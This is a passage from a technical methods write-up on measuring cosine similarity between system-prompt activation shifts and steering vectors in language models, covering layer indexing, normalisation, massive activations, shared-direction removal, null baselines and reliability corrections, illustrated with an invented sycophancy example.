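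**Layer numbers.** Heyman and Vandeputte count layers from 1. Sinii and colleagues count from 0, so the last of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers is their layer 31. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, so the first layer's output is at index 1. Neighbouring layers often have similar hidden states, so an off-by-one error may lower the cosine without making it look suspicious.

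**Normalisation.** Models such as Llama rescale a copy of the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward sublayer, then multiply each entry by a learned weight. Measuring a shift in this copy instead of in the residual stream can change both its length and its direction. For example, a prompt that moves a hidden state from (1, 0) to (2, 0) causes no shift after rescaling. In the Transformers library, the last item in the list of hidden states for Llama models comes after the final normalisation, unlike the items before it.

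Normalisation can also affect what a steering vector does. Sinii and colleagues found that the vectors for layers 23 and 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than those for neighbouring layers, and traced this to the normalisation at the input of layer 25. This is a reason to examine a vector's effect at the next layer, but the comparison should still use the output of the whole layer, before any normalisation.

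**Low precision.** Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Around 64, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so a shift of 0.2 in an entry of that size either disappears or becomes 0.5. Over a whole vector, rounding two hidden states adds an error to their difference of roughly 0.2% of a hidden state's length. This is harmless if the shift is a tenth as long as the hidden state, because the error is then about 2% of the shift, but if the shift is a hundredth as long, the error is about 20%. Rounding in earlier layers adds further error. Converting to 32 bits before subtracting, averaging and multiplying prevents further loss, but it can't restore digits the model has rounded away. For prompts that cause small shifts, it is safer to run the model itself in 32 bits.

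When software processes texts of different lengths together, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If a 50-token answer is followed by 150 padding tokens and we average over all 200, three quarters of the average comes from padding. When the padding is at the end, the last token is a padding token too. The average should include only the answer's tokens. As a check, processing a few texts one at a time should give nearly the same shifts.

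Two tests catch most of the other mistakes. The first is to run the same input twice, ideally in batches of different sizes, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference should be close to zero, and its length shows how much numerical noise to expect. The second is to leave out the prompt, add $\alpha v$ at one layer with the steering code, and measure the shift at the same tokens with the code for prompt shifts. At that layer the shift should equal $\alpha v$, apart from rounding, with a cosine of 1 and a relative error near 0. At earlier layers it should be zero. A reversed subtraction gives a cosine of −1, a wrong layer number makes the shift appear too early or too late, and reading activations after normalisation usually gives a cosine below 1.

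## Removing what all prompt shifts have in common

In the invented example, a sycophancy prompt's shift has a cosine of 0.45 with a sycophancy vector. Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with sycophancy. Hidden states resemble each other whatever the text is about, and subtracting paired runs removes most of that resemblance. But prompts also have some effects in common whatever they ask for, and the subtraction keeps those effects.

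### Why raw hidden states look alike

If hidden states pointed equally in all directions, unrelated ones would have an average cosine of 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found much higher values in three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6, and in the last layer it was almost 1. Researchers call this concentration in a few directions anisotropy. Ethayarajh corrected for it by estimating the average cosine between random words at each layer and subtracting it from every measurement. For example, if random words average 0.99, two states with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average random pair.

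A few entries of the hidden state can cause much of what prompt shifts have in common. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls them rogue dimensions and reports that they dominate similarity measures but are not the dimensions that matter most for the model's behavior. They react strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. The paper reports that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine is above 0.99 between tokens in first position, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere.

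*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes extreme activation values in larger models, some 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two fixed entries of the activation vector, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They hardly change with the input and act like a constant that the model adds inside attention.

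Newer models also have massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of the token with the massive activation keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every model examined so far has them, but that their severity depends on training as well as size. The outliers may be milder at other tokens. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracted the mean hidden state and measured each entry's share of the remaining variance. The largest entry held about 9% on average, ranging from 1% to 17% between models, and the top five together held about 19%.

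A common mean can bring the cosine between two hidden states close to 1 even when the prompts shift them in unrelated directions. Suppose hidden states have three entries and the first is always 20. A text gives (20, 1, 0) without a prompt, (20, 3, 0) under prompt A and (20, 1, 2) under prompt B. The two prompted states have a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting the unprompted state removes the 20 and leaves prompt shifts of (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which have a cosine of 0.

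Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found cosines of 0.98 to 0.99 between activations under a role prompt and activations under the default prompt, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Cosines between raw hidden states are therefore nearly useless for comparing prompts with steering vectors.

### What subtraction leaves behind

Almost any system prompt gives the model an instruction, moves it away from its default assistant character and changes the layout of the input. Subtraction doesn't remove these effects, so the shifts of unrelated prompts have them in common.

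Steering vectors can similarly pick up common structure. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained networks to produce steering vectors for Gemma 2 models from a written instruction. When the network also read the user's request, vectors for different concepts resembled each other. They attribute this to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. The resemblance was much weaker when the network read only the instruction.

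Outlier entries can also remain, because a small percentage change in a huge number can still be large. Suppose a prompt changes 4,095 entries by 0.1 each, which gives a length of 6.4, and also changes one entry from 300 to 306. That single entry makes up 47% of the shift's squared length. If a steering vector has the same change in that entry and is otherwise unrelated, the cosine is 0.47, slightly higher than in our sycophancy example.

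Massive activations can also distort the average shift. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in the text can have a massive activation. If we add a prompt that contains a full stop, a full stop in the question or answer may lose its massive activation, which would produce an enormous shift at that token whatever the prompt asks for. We can find the affected tokens by plotting the length of the shift at each token, and then leave them out of the average.

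A prompt can also lengthen a hidden state without changing its direction. Since hidden states largely share a direction, this shifts the state along their common mean. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured typical lengths of 102, 121 and 150 at layers 19, 20 and 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, and 8.2 at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Their role vectors were about a tenth as long as a typical hidden state, so about 12 at Qwen's layer 20. Making a hidden state 5% longer at that layer shifts it by about 6. If the total shift has length 12, this gives it a cosine of 0.5 with the state's own direction. If flattering texts also have longer hidden states than plain ones, the steering vector could have a similar cosine with that direction. The change in length alone would then add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the cosine between the prompt shift and the steering vector.

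To check for this, we can split each shift into a part along the unprompted hidden state and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part usually matters more for what the model computes next, because the normalisation at the start of the next layer largely undoes a pure change in length. The length still has some effect, because whatever later layers add is smaller relative to a longer hidden state.

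### One direction shared by six roles

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues measured a shared component most directly. They used six roles: a mergers and acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, an administrative assistant, an athlete and a cashier. The model answered the same 90 questions in each role, 15 from each role's field. A judge model scored how well each answer expressed the role, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 2 out of 3. They weighted each answer's difference from the default answer by its score, gave questions inside and outside the role's field equal influence, and averaged each role's 30 extractions.

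They then took the mean of the six role vectors as the shared direction. At a sampling temperature of 1, it accounted for 36 to 76% of each vector's squared length in Qwen and 65 to 84% in Llama. Part of this overlap arises because each vector contributes to the mean. Six perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have 17% of their squared length along their mean, but the observed shares are at least twice that.

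Nobody knows yet what this direction represents. It is only weakly related to answer length, and the formatting instruction can't explain it because the default prompt contained the same instruction. In Qwen, it may partly represent the loss of the default identity line, which the role prompts replaced. Llama has no such line, yet its shared component is larger. About a fifth of Llama's answers contained explicit mentions of the role, such as "As a corporate M&A lawyer", but removing those answers left the average share at 72%. The researchers suggest comparing this direction with the one *The Assistant Axis* describes for the default assistant character.

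Subtracting the mean of the six vectors made the roles much easier to tell apart. The table shows the results at temperature 1. "Home" questions come from a role's own field, and "away" questions come from the other roles' fields.

| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the lawyer and the law professor | 49–53° | 78–80° | 37° | 76° |
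| Angle between the two professors | 54–58° | 85–87° | 42° | 84° |
| Cosine between home and away vectors, same role | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Cosine between home and away vectors, different roles | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.55 | −0.07 |

In Llama, the cashier's away vector was closest to the cashier's own home average in only 20% of extractions before the subtraction and in all of them afterwards. However, the subtraction also makes vectors for the same role less similar, both across questions and across repeated extractions, because it removes a consistent part of each vector and leaves most of the noise.

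The slightly negative cosines between different roles don't mean that the roles are opposites. Once we subtract their mean, the vectors sum to zero, so some must point away from others. For $K$ centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is exactly

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which is −0.2 for six roles. An angle of 78° corresponds to a cosine of about 0.2, so the lawyer and the law professor still have something in common beyond what all six roles share.

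In Qwen, the researchers also steered with each part separately. The whole vector raised the share of successful answers by 22.8 percentage points. The role-specific part alone raised it by 16.9 points, the shared part by 4.4 and a random direction by 2.4. The shared part was on average about 14% longer than the role-specific part when they injected it, so a lack of strength doesn't explain its small effect. The measure of success may explain some of it, because an answer had to express one particular occupation to count. A direction that makes the model adopt some role or other would score low even if it changed the answers a lot. The experiment covers only one model at one temperature.

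We can't infer a component's importance from its length. The shared part made up much of the vectors' length but contributed little to their measured effect. In the Gemma and Qwen models studied in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a peacekeeper had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value with a vector made by Contrastive Activation Addition, so at most 3% of their squared length lay along that vector. *Playing Devil's Advocate* notes that such a small component could still have a large influence on behaviour.

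### Removing the shared direction in the sycophancy example

Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 along the shared direction. Projecting it out means subtracting from each vector its component along $u$:

$$s' = s - (s\cdot u)\,u, \qquad v' = v - (v\cdot u)\,u$$

The cosine between the remainders depends only on the three original cosines:

$$\cos(s',v') = \frac{\cos(s,v)-\cos(s,u)\cos(v,u)}{\sqrt{1-\cos^2(s,u)}\;\sqrt{1-\cos^2(v,u)}}$$

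Suppose we average the shifts from many prompts unrelated to sycophancy to get $u$. Our sycophancy shift has a cosine of 0.6 with $u$, and the steering vector has a cosine of 0.5 with $u$. The shared direction then accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the 0.45 cosine between the shift and the steering vector, or two thirds. After we remove $u$ from both, the cosine between the remainders is 0.15 / (0.80 × 0.87) ≈ 0.22.

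We can check this with the lengths. The shift of length 8 has a component of 4.8 along $u$ and a remainder of length 6.4. The steering vector of length 10 has a component of 5 along $u$ and a remainder of length 8.66. The inner product of the two vectors is 8 × 10 × 0.45 = 36, of which 4.8 × 5 = 24 comes from the shared direction. The other 12 comes from the remainders, and dividing it by the product of their lengths, 6.4 × 8.66, again gives a cosine of 0.22.

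Removing a shared direction doesn't always lower the cosine. In the table, the original cosine is always 0.45.

| Cosine of shift with $u$ | Cosine of vector with $u$ | Supplied by $u$ | Cosine of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.12 | 0.73 |

In the third row, the steering vector has no component along $u$. The shared part of the shift therefore adds to the shift's length but not to its dot product with the steering vector, so removing it raises the cosine. This could happen with a steering vector made from flattering and plain answers without instructions, since neither group contains the effect of being instructed.

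The shared direction matters even more if we want to imitate the whole shift. In our example, it accounts for 36% of the shift's squared length, while the sycophancy vector accounts for 20%. Adding a vector along the shared direction would therefore bring the model closer to the prompted state than adding the sycophancy vector, with a relative error of 0.80 instead of 0.89. But if the shared direction behaves like the shared part of the role vectors in Qwen, adding it would do little to make the model flattering.

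### Other remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Centring across prompts | Subtracts the average shift of many prompts | The result depends on which prompts we choose |
| Projecting out $u$ | Removes everything along the shared direction | Also removes any part of the trait's effect along it |
| Dropping or clipping outlier entries | Stops a few entries from dominating | Hides real effects in those entries |
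| Standardising | Divides each entry by its standard deviation over ordinary texts | Gives entries that hardly vary as much weight as the rest |
| Whitening | Standardises and also removes correlations between entries | Needs many hidden states and can magnify noise |
| Causal inner product | Weights directions by their effect on the scores of possible next tokens | Has a clear justification only at the model's output |

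Centring subtracts the same vector from every shift, while projecting out removes each shift's entire component along $u$. If a sycophancy prompt moves the hidden state twice as far along $u$ as the average prompt does, centring leaves half of that movement and projecting out leaves none. Centring is therefore the safer choice when the amount of movement along $u$ might be part of the effect. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a similar step for making steering vectors. When no matched contrast is available, researchers can subtract the mean activation over the whole dataset from the mean over examples that show the behaviour, which reduces the influence of general biases in the model.

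A sensible first check for outlier entries is to recompute the cosine without the five or ten entries that contribute most to the inner product. If the cosine drops from 0.45 to 0.1, the result depends on those entries. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* uses a milder check that limits the five most variable entries to three standard deviations from their mean. These changes should apply only to the comparison. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as indispensable to the models that have them, so deleting them while the model runs could damage its output.

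Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which can completely change a comparison. Suppose one entry of a model's hidden states has a standard deviation of 10 and another has a standard deviation of 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but dividing each entry by its standard deviation turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. The new cosine no longer describes the vector that steering actually adds. Adding (10, −1) to a hidden state still moves the first entry by 10, even if a change of that size is ordinary for that entry.

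Whitening goes further and replaces the usual inner product with

$$s^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. For hidden states with 4,096 entries, this matrix has about 8.4 million distinct values, and it has no inverse if we estimate it from 4,096 states or fewer. Even with more data, dividing by the variance magnifies directions in which hidden states barely vary, and in those directions the measured shift may be mostly noise. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ limits this, but then the result depends on the constant.

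Park, Choe and Veitch take a different approach with their causal inner product, which they designed to make concepts that can vary independently perpendicular to each other. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final hidden state with a vector for that token, called its unembedding vector $\gamma$. For differences between final hidden states, their estimate of the inner product amounts to

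$$s^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,v$$

with the covariance taken over the vocabulary. This has a simple interpretation. If we ignore the final normalisation, a shift $s$ changes a token's score by $\gamma\cdot s$. The cosine under this inner product is therefore the correlation, across all tokens, between the score changes caused by the prompt shift and those caused by the steering vector. That is a useful quantity at the last layer. At layer 16, later layers still have to process both vectors, so their immediate effect on the scores may say little about what the model will write.

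### When removal discards the effect

The shared component can be part of what we want to study. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) tested this with emotions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli built the vectors from the difference between emotional and neutral recordings, not from prompts. At the layers used for steering, a single direction accounted for 61 to 64% of the squared length of the four emotion vectors, similar to the share for the role vectors. Kuli removed half or all of each vector's component along this direction, rescaled the vectors to equal length, and steered 240 sentences with each. The table shows the average probability that a classifier assigned to the intended emotion.

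| Emotion | Whole vector | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.184 | 0.288 | 0.016 |
| Happy | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.205 |
| Sad | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.701 |
| Surprise | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Removing half of the shared component made the angry vector work better, but removing all of it eliminated its effect. The sad vector worked almost as well without the component, while the surprise vector got worse when any of it was removed. This may be because anger, happiness and surprise all involve high arousal. If the shared direction represents arousal, an angry vector without it may no longer produce angry-sounding text. The rescaling may also have contributed, since it magnified the noise left in the shortened vectors.

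Sycophancy could have the same problem. If instructions in general make a model more compliant, and compliance is part of sycophancy, projecting out the shared direction also removes some sycophancy. The risk is greater when the reference prompts resemble the one we are testing. A shared direction computed from prompts for a shop assistant, a receptionist and a tour guide probably contains a lot of agreeableness. It is better to use several dozen varied instructions with the same layout, such as writing in short sentences, using metric units or answering as a geologist, and to leave out the tested prompt and its paraphrases. A neutral comparison run already removes some of what instructions have in common, so anyone who uses one should measure the reference prompts against the same run.

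We should remove the shared component if we want to know whether the agreement between the steering vector and the prompt's shift is specific to sycophancy. When testing whether the vector can replace the prompt, we should keep it, because the prompt causes that part of the shift too.

In either case, I would report the cosine before and after removal (0.45 and 0.22 in our example), the cosines of the shift and the steering vector with the shared direction (0.6 and 0.5), and a description of the prompts used to compute that direction. Readers can then use 0.45 if they think the shared direction is part of sycophancy, and 0.22 otherwise. It also helps to steer with the remainder $v'$ alone. If the model still becomes flattering, the removal has probably kept the part of the vector that causes flattery.

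## Chance levels and the highest cosine that noise allows

In the invented example, the sycophancy prompt's shift has a cosine of 0.45 with the sycophancy vector. To judge that number, we need to know what cosine to expect if the two had nothing specific in common, and how high it could be if their true directions were identical. The chance level is usually above 0 because unrelated vectors in a language model tend to point in slightly similar directions, and the maximum is below 1 because both vectors are averages over a limited number of texts.

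### Five baselines

The table goes from the weakest null baseline to the strongest.

| Baseline | What to compare | What a clearly higher cosine rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | The shift with vectors that point anywhere | Two arbitrary vectors of this size would agree as well |
| Matched covariance | The steering vector with random vectors that vary as real shifts do | The agreement exists only because real shifts occupy few directions |
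| Shuffled labels | The shift with vectors rebuilt after mixing up the flattering and plain examples | Any way of dividing the same texts would do as well |
| Unrelated prompts | The steering vector with the shifts of other prompts | Any system prompt would do as well |
| Unrelated traits | The shift with steering vectors for other traits | Any steering vector would do as well |

**Random directions.** If two vectors with $d$ entries point in independent, uniformly random directions, their cosine $z$ has a density proportional to

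$$(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives for a study of text embeddings. The mean is 0 and the variance is $1/d$, so with 4,096 entries the typical cosine is 1/64, or 0.016. Measurements agree with this. In Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 entries, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and the direction for declining to answer.

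Our cosine of 0.45 is 29 standard deviations above the random baseline of 0, but a cosine of 0.06 would also pass this test easily. Almost any two vectors from the same model would pass it, so the baseline is useful mainly for catching errors in the code.

**Matched covariance.** Real shifts vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent random vectors with mean zero and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of real prompt shifts. The average of $(x\cdot y)^2$ is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2$ and the average squared length is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The typical cosine is therefore about

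$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma^2}}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}$$

If the shifts spread equally over 40 directions and not at all over the others, this gives 1/√40, or 0.16, the same as if the activation vectors had only 40 entries. When the spread is uneven, the effective dimension is 1 divided by the square of this ratio. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) likewise derives an effective dimension for word embeddings from the inverse of the variance of their cosines.

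The 0.16 applies to two random vectors. The typical cosine between a random draw and a particular steering vector may be higher or lower, because it is the square root of the share of variance that lies along that vector. If 10% of the variance of real shifts lies along the sycophancy vector, the typical cosine is 0.32. It is therefore better to compute the cosines of many random draws with the actual steering vector. A draw can be made without the full covariance matrix by subtracting the mean from each real shift, multiplying each result by its own random number from a normal distribution, and adding them up. These draws have the same covariance as the real shifts except for overall scale, which doesn't affect a cosine.

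A simpler option is to subtract one real hidden state from another. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) does this with hidden states from a sample of 2 million tokens, because earlier studies had perturbed GPT-2 in uniformly random directions, which don't resemble real activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses 40 such differences and calls them its most stringent baseline among directions that don't represent a feature. Both papers study how models react to perturbations, but the same differences can serve as a baseline for cosines. However, these differences follow the variation in hidden states between texts, and prompt shifts may vary in other directions.

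**Shuffled labels.** For a steering vector built from pairs of flattering and plain answers, we toss a coin for each pair, swap the two answers if it comes up heads, and recompute the vector. The texts and questions stay the same, and only the information about which answer is flattering disappears. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $\hat s$ the prompt shift scaled to length 1. The typical cosine between the shift and the shuffled vectors is then about

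$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\hat s\cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}}$$

The typical size of the shuffled vectors' cosine with the shift is a kind of average of the individual pairs' cosines, ignoring their signs. If each pair's difference has a cosine of about 0.2 with the shift, the shuffled vectors' cosines are also about 0.2 in size, whether we have 50 pairs or 5,000. Adding pairs makes the real vector more accurate but doesn't lower this baseline. The test also can't detect other properties that vary with the labels. If the flattering answers are longer than the plain ones, the real vector includes an effect of length, while the shuffled vectors mostly don't.

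**Unrelated prompts.** For this baseline, we measure the shifts that several dozen other prompts cause, in the same way as for the sycophancy prompt. Suppose these shifts have an average cosine of 0.30 with the sycophancy vector, which is the amount the shared component contributed earlier. Most of the sycophancy prompt's margin over random directions is then unrelated to sycophancy, and the remaining 0.15 is specific to it.

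The spread of the unrelated prompts matters as well as their average. If $k$ of $B$ unrelated prompts have a cosine at least as high as the sycophancy prompt's, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 39 unrelated prompts, all below 0.45, this gives 0.025. With ten it can't go below 0.09, however high the observed cosine is.

**Unrelated traits.** We keep the sycophancy prompt and replace the steering vector with one for an unrelated trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* defines such a cosine for any pair of traits, between the shift from an instruction for one trait and a separately learned direction for the other. Computing it for every pair gives a grid that contains both of the last two baselines, because it pairs each prompt with the vectors for all the other traits and each vector with all the other prompts.

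It is hard to decide which traits are unrelated. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) finds notable overlaps between personality directions, such as agreeableness and openness, and treats pairs with a cosine above 0.5 as strongly overlapping. If the sycophancy shift has as high a cosine with an agreeableness vector as with the sycophancy vector, the match is not specific to sycophancy, but the prompt may still have its intended effect. Traits that oppose sycophancy, such as bluntness, make the baseline too easy to beat. It is best to choose the traits before looking at any cosines.

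### How noise lowers a cosine

Suppose we average the shifts from $n$ independent questions. The result is the true mean $\mu$ plus an error whose expected squared length is $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance of the shifts from one question to the next. The reliability of the average is the share of its expected squared length that comes from the true mean:

$$R = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n}$$

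In a space with many dimensions, the error is usually almost perpendicular to other vectors, so it lengthens the vector but barely changes its inner product with them. Two averages from separate samples of $n$ questions each therefore have an expected cosine of about $R$, even though they estimate the same direction.

We can estimate $R$ from the data. Split the questions at random into two halves, average each half, and compute the cosine $r$ between the two averages. Each half has only $n/2$ questions and so twice the error, which makes $r$ lower than $R$. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

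$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The result from a single split depends partly on chance. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), a paper on models that predict brain activity, gives the usual remedy, which is to average the result over many random splits and replace a negative average with zero.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives the corresponding formula for a difference in means and checks it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Vectors computed from halves of this sample had a cosine of 0.979 to 0.994 with each other, depending on the layer, and the formula predicted these values to within 0.0008. The derivation assumes equal noise in all directions, which real activations don't have, but to a first approximation only the total amount of noise matters.

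Harmful and harmless prompts differ a lot, so this is an easy case. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that, for Llama-2-7B-Chat, vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those built from 200 to 500 examples agreed with cosines above 0.99.

Comparing a sample with a larger one that contains it can overestimate reliability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors from random subsets with a vector from all 500 pairs, for 36 behaviours in the same Llama model. With 100 pairs, most behaviours reached a cosine above 0.9. But the 100 pairs are among the 500, so pure noise would give a cosine of √(100/500), or about 0.45. After correcting for this overlap, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a reliability of only about 0.76 for the 100-pair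 vector, which is roughly the cosine we would expect between two vectors from separate sets of 100 pairs.

### The ceiling and the corrected cosine

A prompt shift and a steering vector both contain noise. If the errors are independent, the inner product keeps its expected value while both lengths grow, and we get

$$\cos_{\text{observed}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

The square root is the reliability ceiling, since it is the cosine we would expect to observe if the true directions were identical.

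In the sycophancy example, suppose the prompt shifts computed from two halves of the questions have a cosine of 0.82 with each other, and the steering vectors computed from two halves of the flattering and plain texts have a cosine of 0.67.

| | Cosine between halves | Reliability of the full average |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shift | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Steering vector | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The ceiling is √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.85, so the corrected cosine is 0.45 / 0.85 = 0.53. Removing the noise from the lengths gives the same result. Noise accounts for a tenth of the shift's squared length of 64, so the true shift has length 7.6 instead of 8. It also accounts for a fifth of the steering vector's squared length of 100, so that vector's true length is 8.9 instead of 10. Dividing the inner product of 36 by 7.6 × 8.9 gives 0.53.

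So noise explains only a small part of the gap between 0.45 and 1. Using four times as many texts would raise the steering vector's reliability from 0.80 to 0.94, but the observed cosine would rise only to about 0.49.

The baseline needs the same correction. If the unrelated prompts' shifts are as reliable as the sycophancy prompt's, their cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.35. We can compare the uncorrected cosines (0.45 and 0.30) or the corrected ones (0.53 and 0.35), but comparing the corrected 0.53 with the uncorrected 0.30 would exaggerate the part specific to sycophancy.

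The correction is especially useful when a low observed value might be due to noise. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant context changes the accuracy of eight models on individual questions, and found almost no correlation between models in these changes. On MMLU-Pro, each model's changes had a reliability of at least 0.75. Noise could therefore have hidden at most a quarter of any true correlation, so the near-zero values mean that the models have little in common in this respect.

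### When the correction fails

The correction mainly requires that the errors in the two vectors be independent. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), which derives a similar correction, also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values. The errors are not independent if the prompt shift and the steering vector share questions, answers or a comparison run. Dividing by the ceiling then magnifies any agreement that the shared noise created.

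One of Varshney's experiments has this kind of shared noise. Varshney computed a direction for refusing requests in the full-precision Qwen model and again in a copy with weights rounded to 8 bits. The two directions had a cosine of 0.9999, although directions computed from halves of the sample had a cosine of only about 0.98. The cosine between the models was higher because both directions came from the same 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts, so their errors were nearly identical. The correction would give a cosine slightly above 1 here.

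Low reliabilities can also push a corrected correlation outside the possible range. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) correlated two measures of how difficult an image is for a neural network, separately for each of 100 classes of images. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative, and the standard correction returned impossible correlations in 70 of the classes, the largest about 24,000. The paper also proves that using separate training runs for the correlation and the reliabilities doesn't solve this. It proposes correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the correction small.

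Reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 are high enough to avoid this problem by a wide margin. But if the steering vectors computed from each half of the texts had a cosine of 0.1, we should conclude that we need more texts.

### Answers, questions and wordings

A reliability always refers to a particular source of variation. If we run the same prompt on the same questions and only sample new answers, a high reliability means sampling randomness has little effect. It does not measure the effect of changing the questions or rewording the prompt.

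Suppose we use $W$ wordings of a prompt and $Q$ questions, and sample $A$ answers to each question under each wording. In a simple model where the sources of variation add up, the reliability for sycophancy prompts in general is

$$R = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \dfrac{V_W}{W} + \dfrac{V_Q}{Q} + \dfrac{V_A}{WQA}}$$

where $V_W$, $V_Q$ and $V_A$ are the variances due to wordings, questions and sampled answers. Sampling more answers shrinks only the last term. With one wording, no number of questions can reduce $V_W$, and splitting the questions won't reveal it because both halves contain the same wording.

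Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each role 30 times, which provides the most detailed measurements of the variation that comes from sampling answers. The table gives the lowest and highest role averages for the cosine between two single extractions, and the lowest role's value for the cosine between the averages of two random halves of 15. The Qwen values also cover three layers.

| Model | Temperature | Two single extractions | Two averages of 15 |
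|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.997–1.000 | 0.9998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 0.938–0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.915–0.977 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 0.898–0.964 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.995–0.998 | 0.9997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 0.930–0.969 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 0.907–0.954 | 0.993 |

The values at temperature 0 are not evidence of stability, since the model then writes the same answers every time. At higher temperatures, the last column follows almost entirely from the one before it. For $k$ extractions instead of two halves, the Spearman-Brown formula is

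$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ = 0.915 and $k$ = 15, the formula predicts 0.994, which is the value the researchers measured. A split-half cosine of 0.993 or more therefore means that single extractions agree fairly well and that averaging 15 of them removes most of the remaining sampling noise.

Changing the questions has a much larger effect. At temperature 1, a role's vectors from questions inside and outside its own field had average cosines of only 0.79 in Qwen and 0.77 in Llama. These cosines compare single extractions, so sampling noise also lowers them. Repeated extractions from the inside questions alone had an average cosine of 0.89 in Qwen and 0.81 in Llama, and those from the outside questions alone had 0.96 in both. This puts the ceilings at about 0.93 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama, and dividing by them gives corrected cosines of roughly 0.85 and 0.88. In both models,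 more than half of the gap between the observed cosine and 1 remains after this correction, which could be due to the difference in field or to the particular choice of 15 inside questions.

The corresponding cosines between different roles, 0.37 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, are an unrelated-prompt baseline. Much of the 0.77 in Llama is therefore not specific to the role. The baseline may be a little too high, because vectors for different roles share some questions, and therefore noise from the default answers, while the inside and outside vectors of a single role do not.

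Other work on the effect of questions is harder to interpret. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors for the same cue from different question sets in Gemma-3 12B. The vectors from two sets and from a pool of all three had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other, but the vector from the third set was not similar to any of them. That vector came from layer 3, much earlier than a typical steering layer, so the difference may be due to the layer rather than the questions. The pool also includes the other two sets, which raises its cosines with their vectors.

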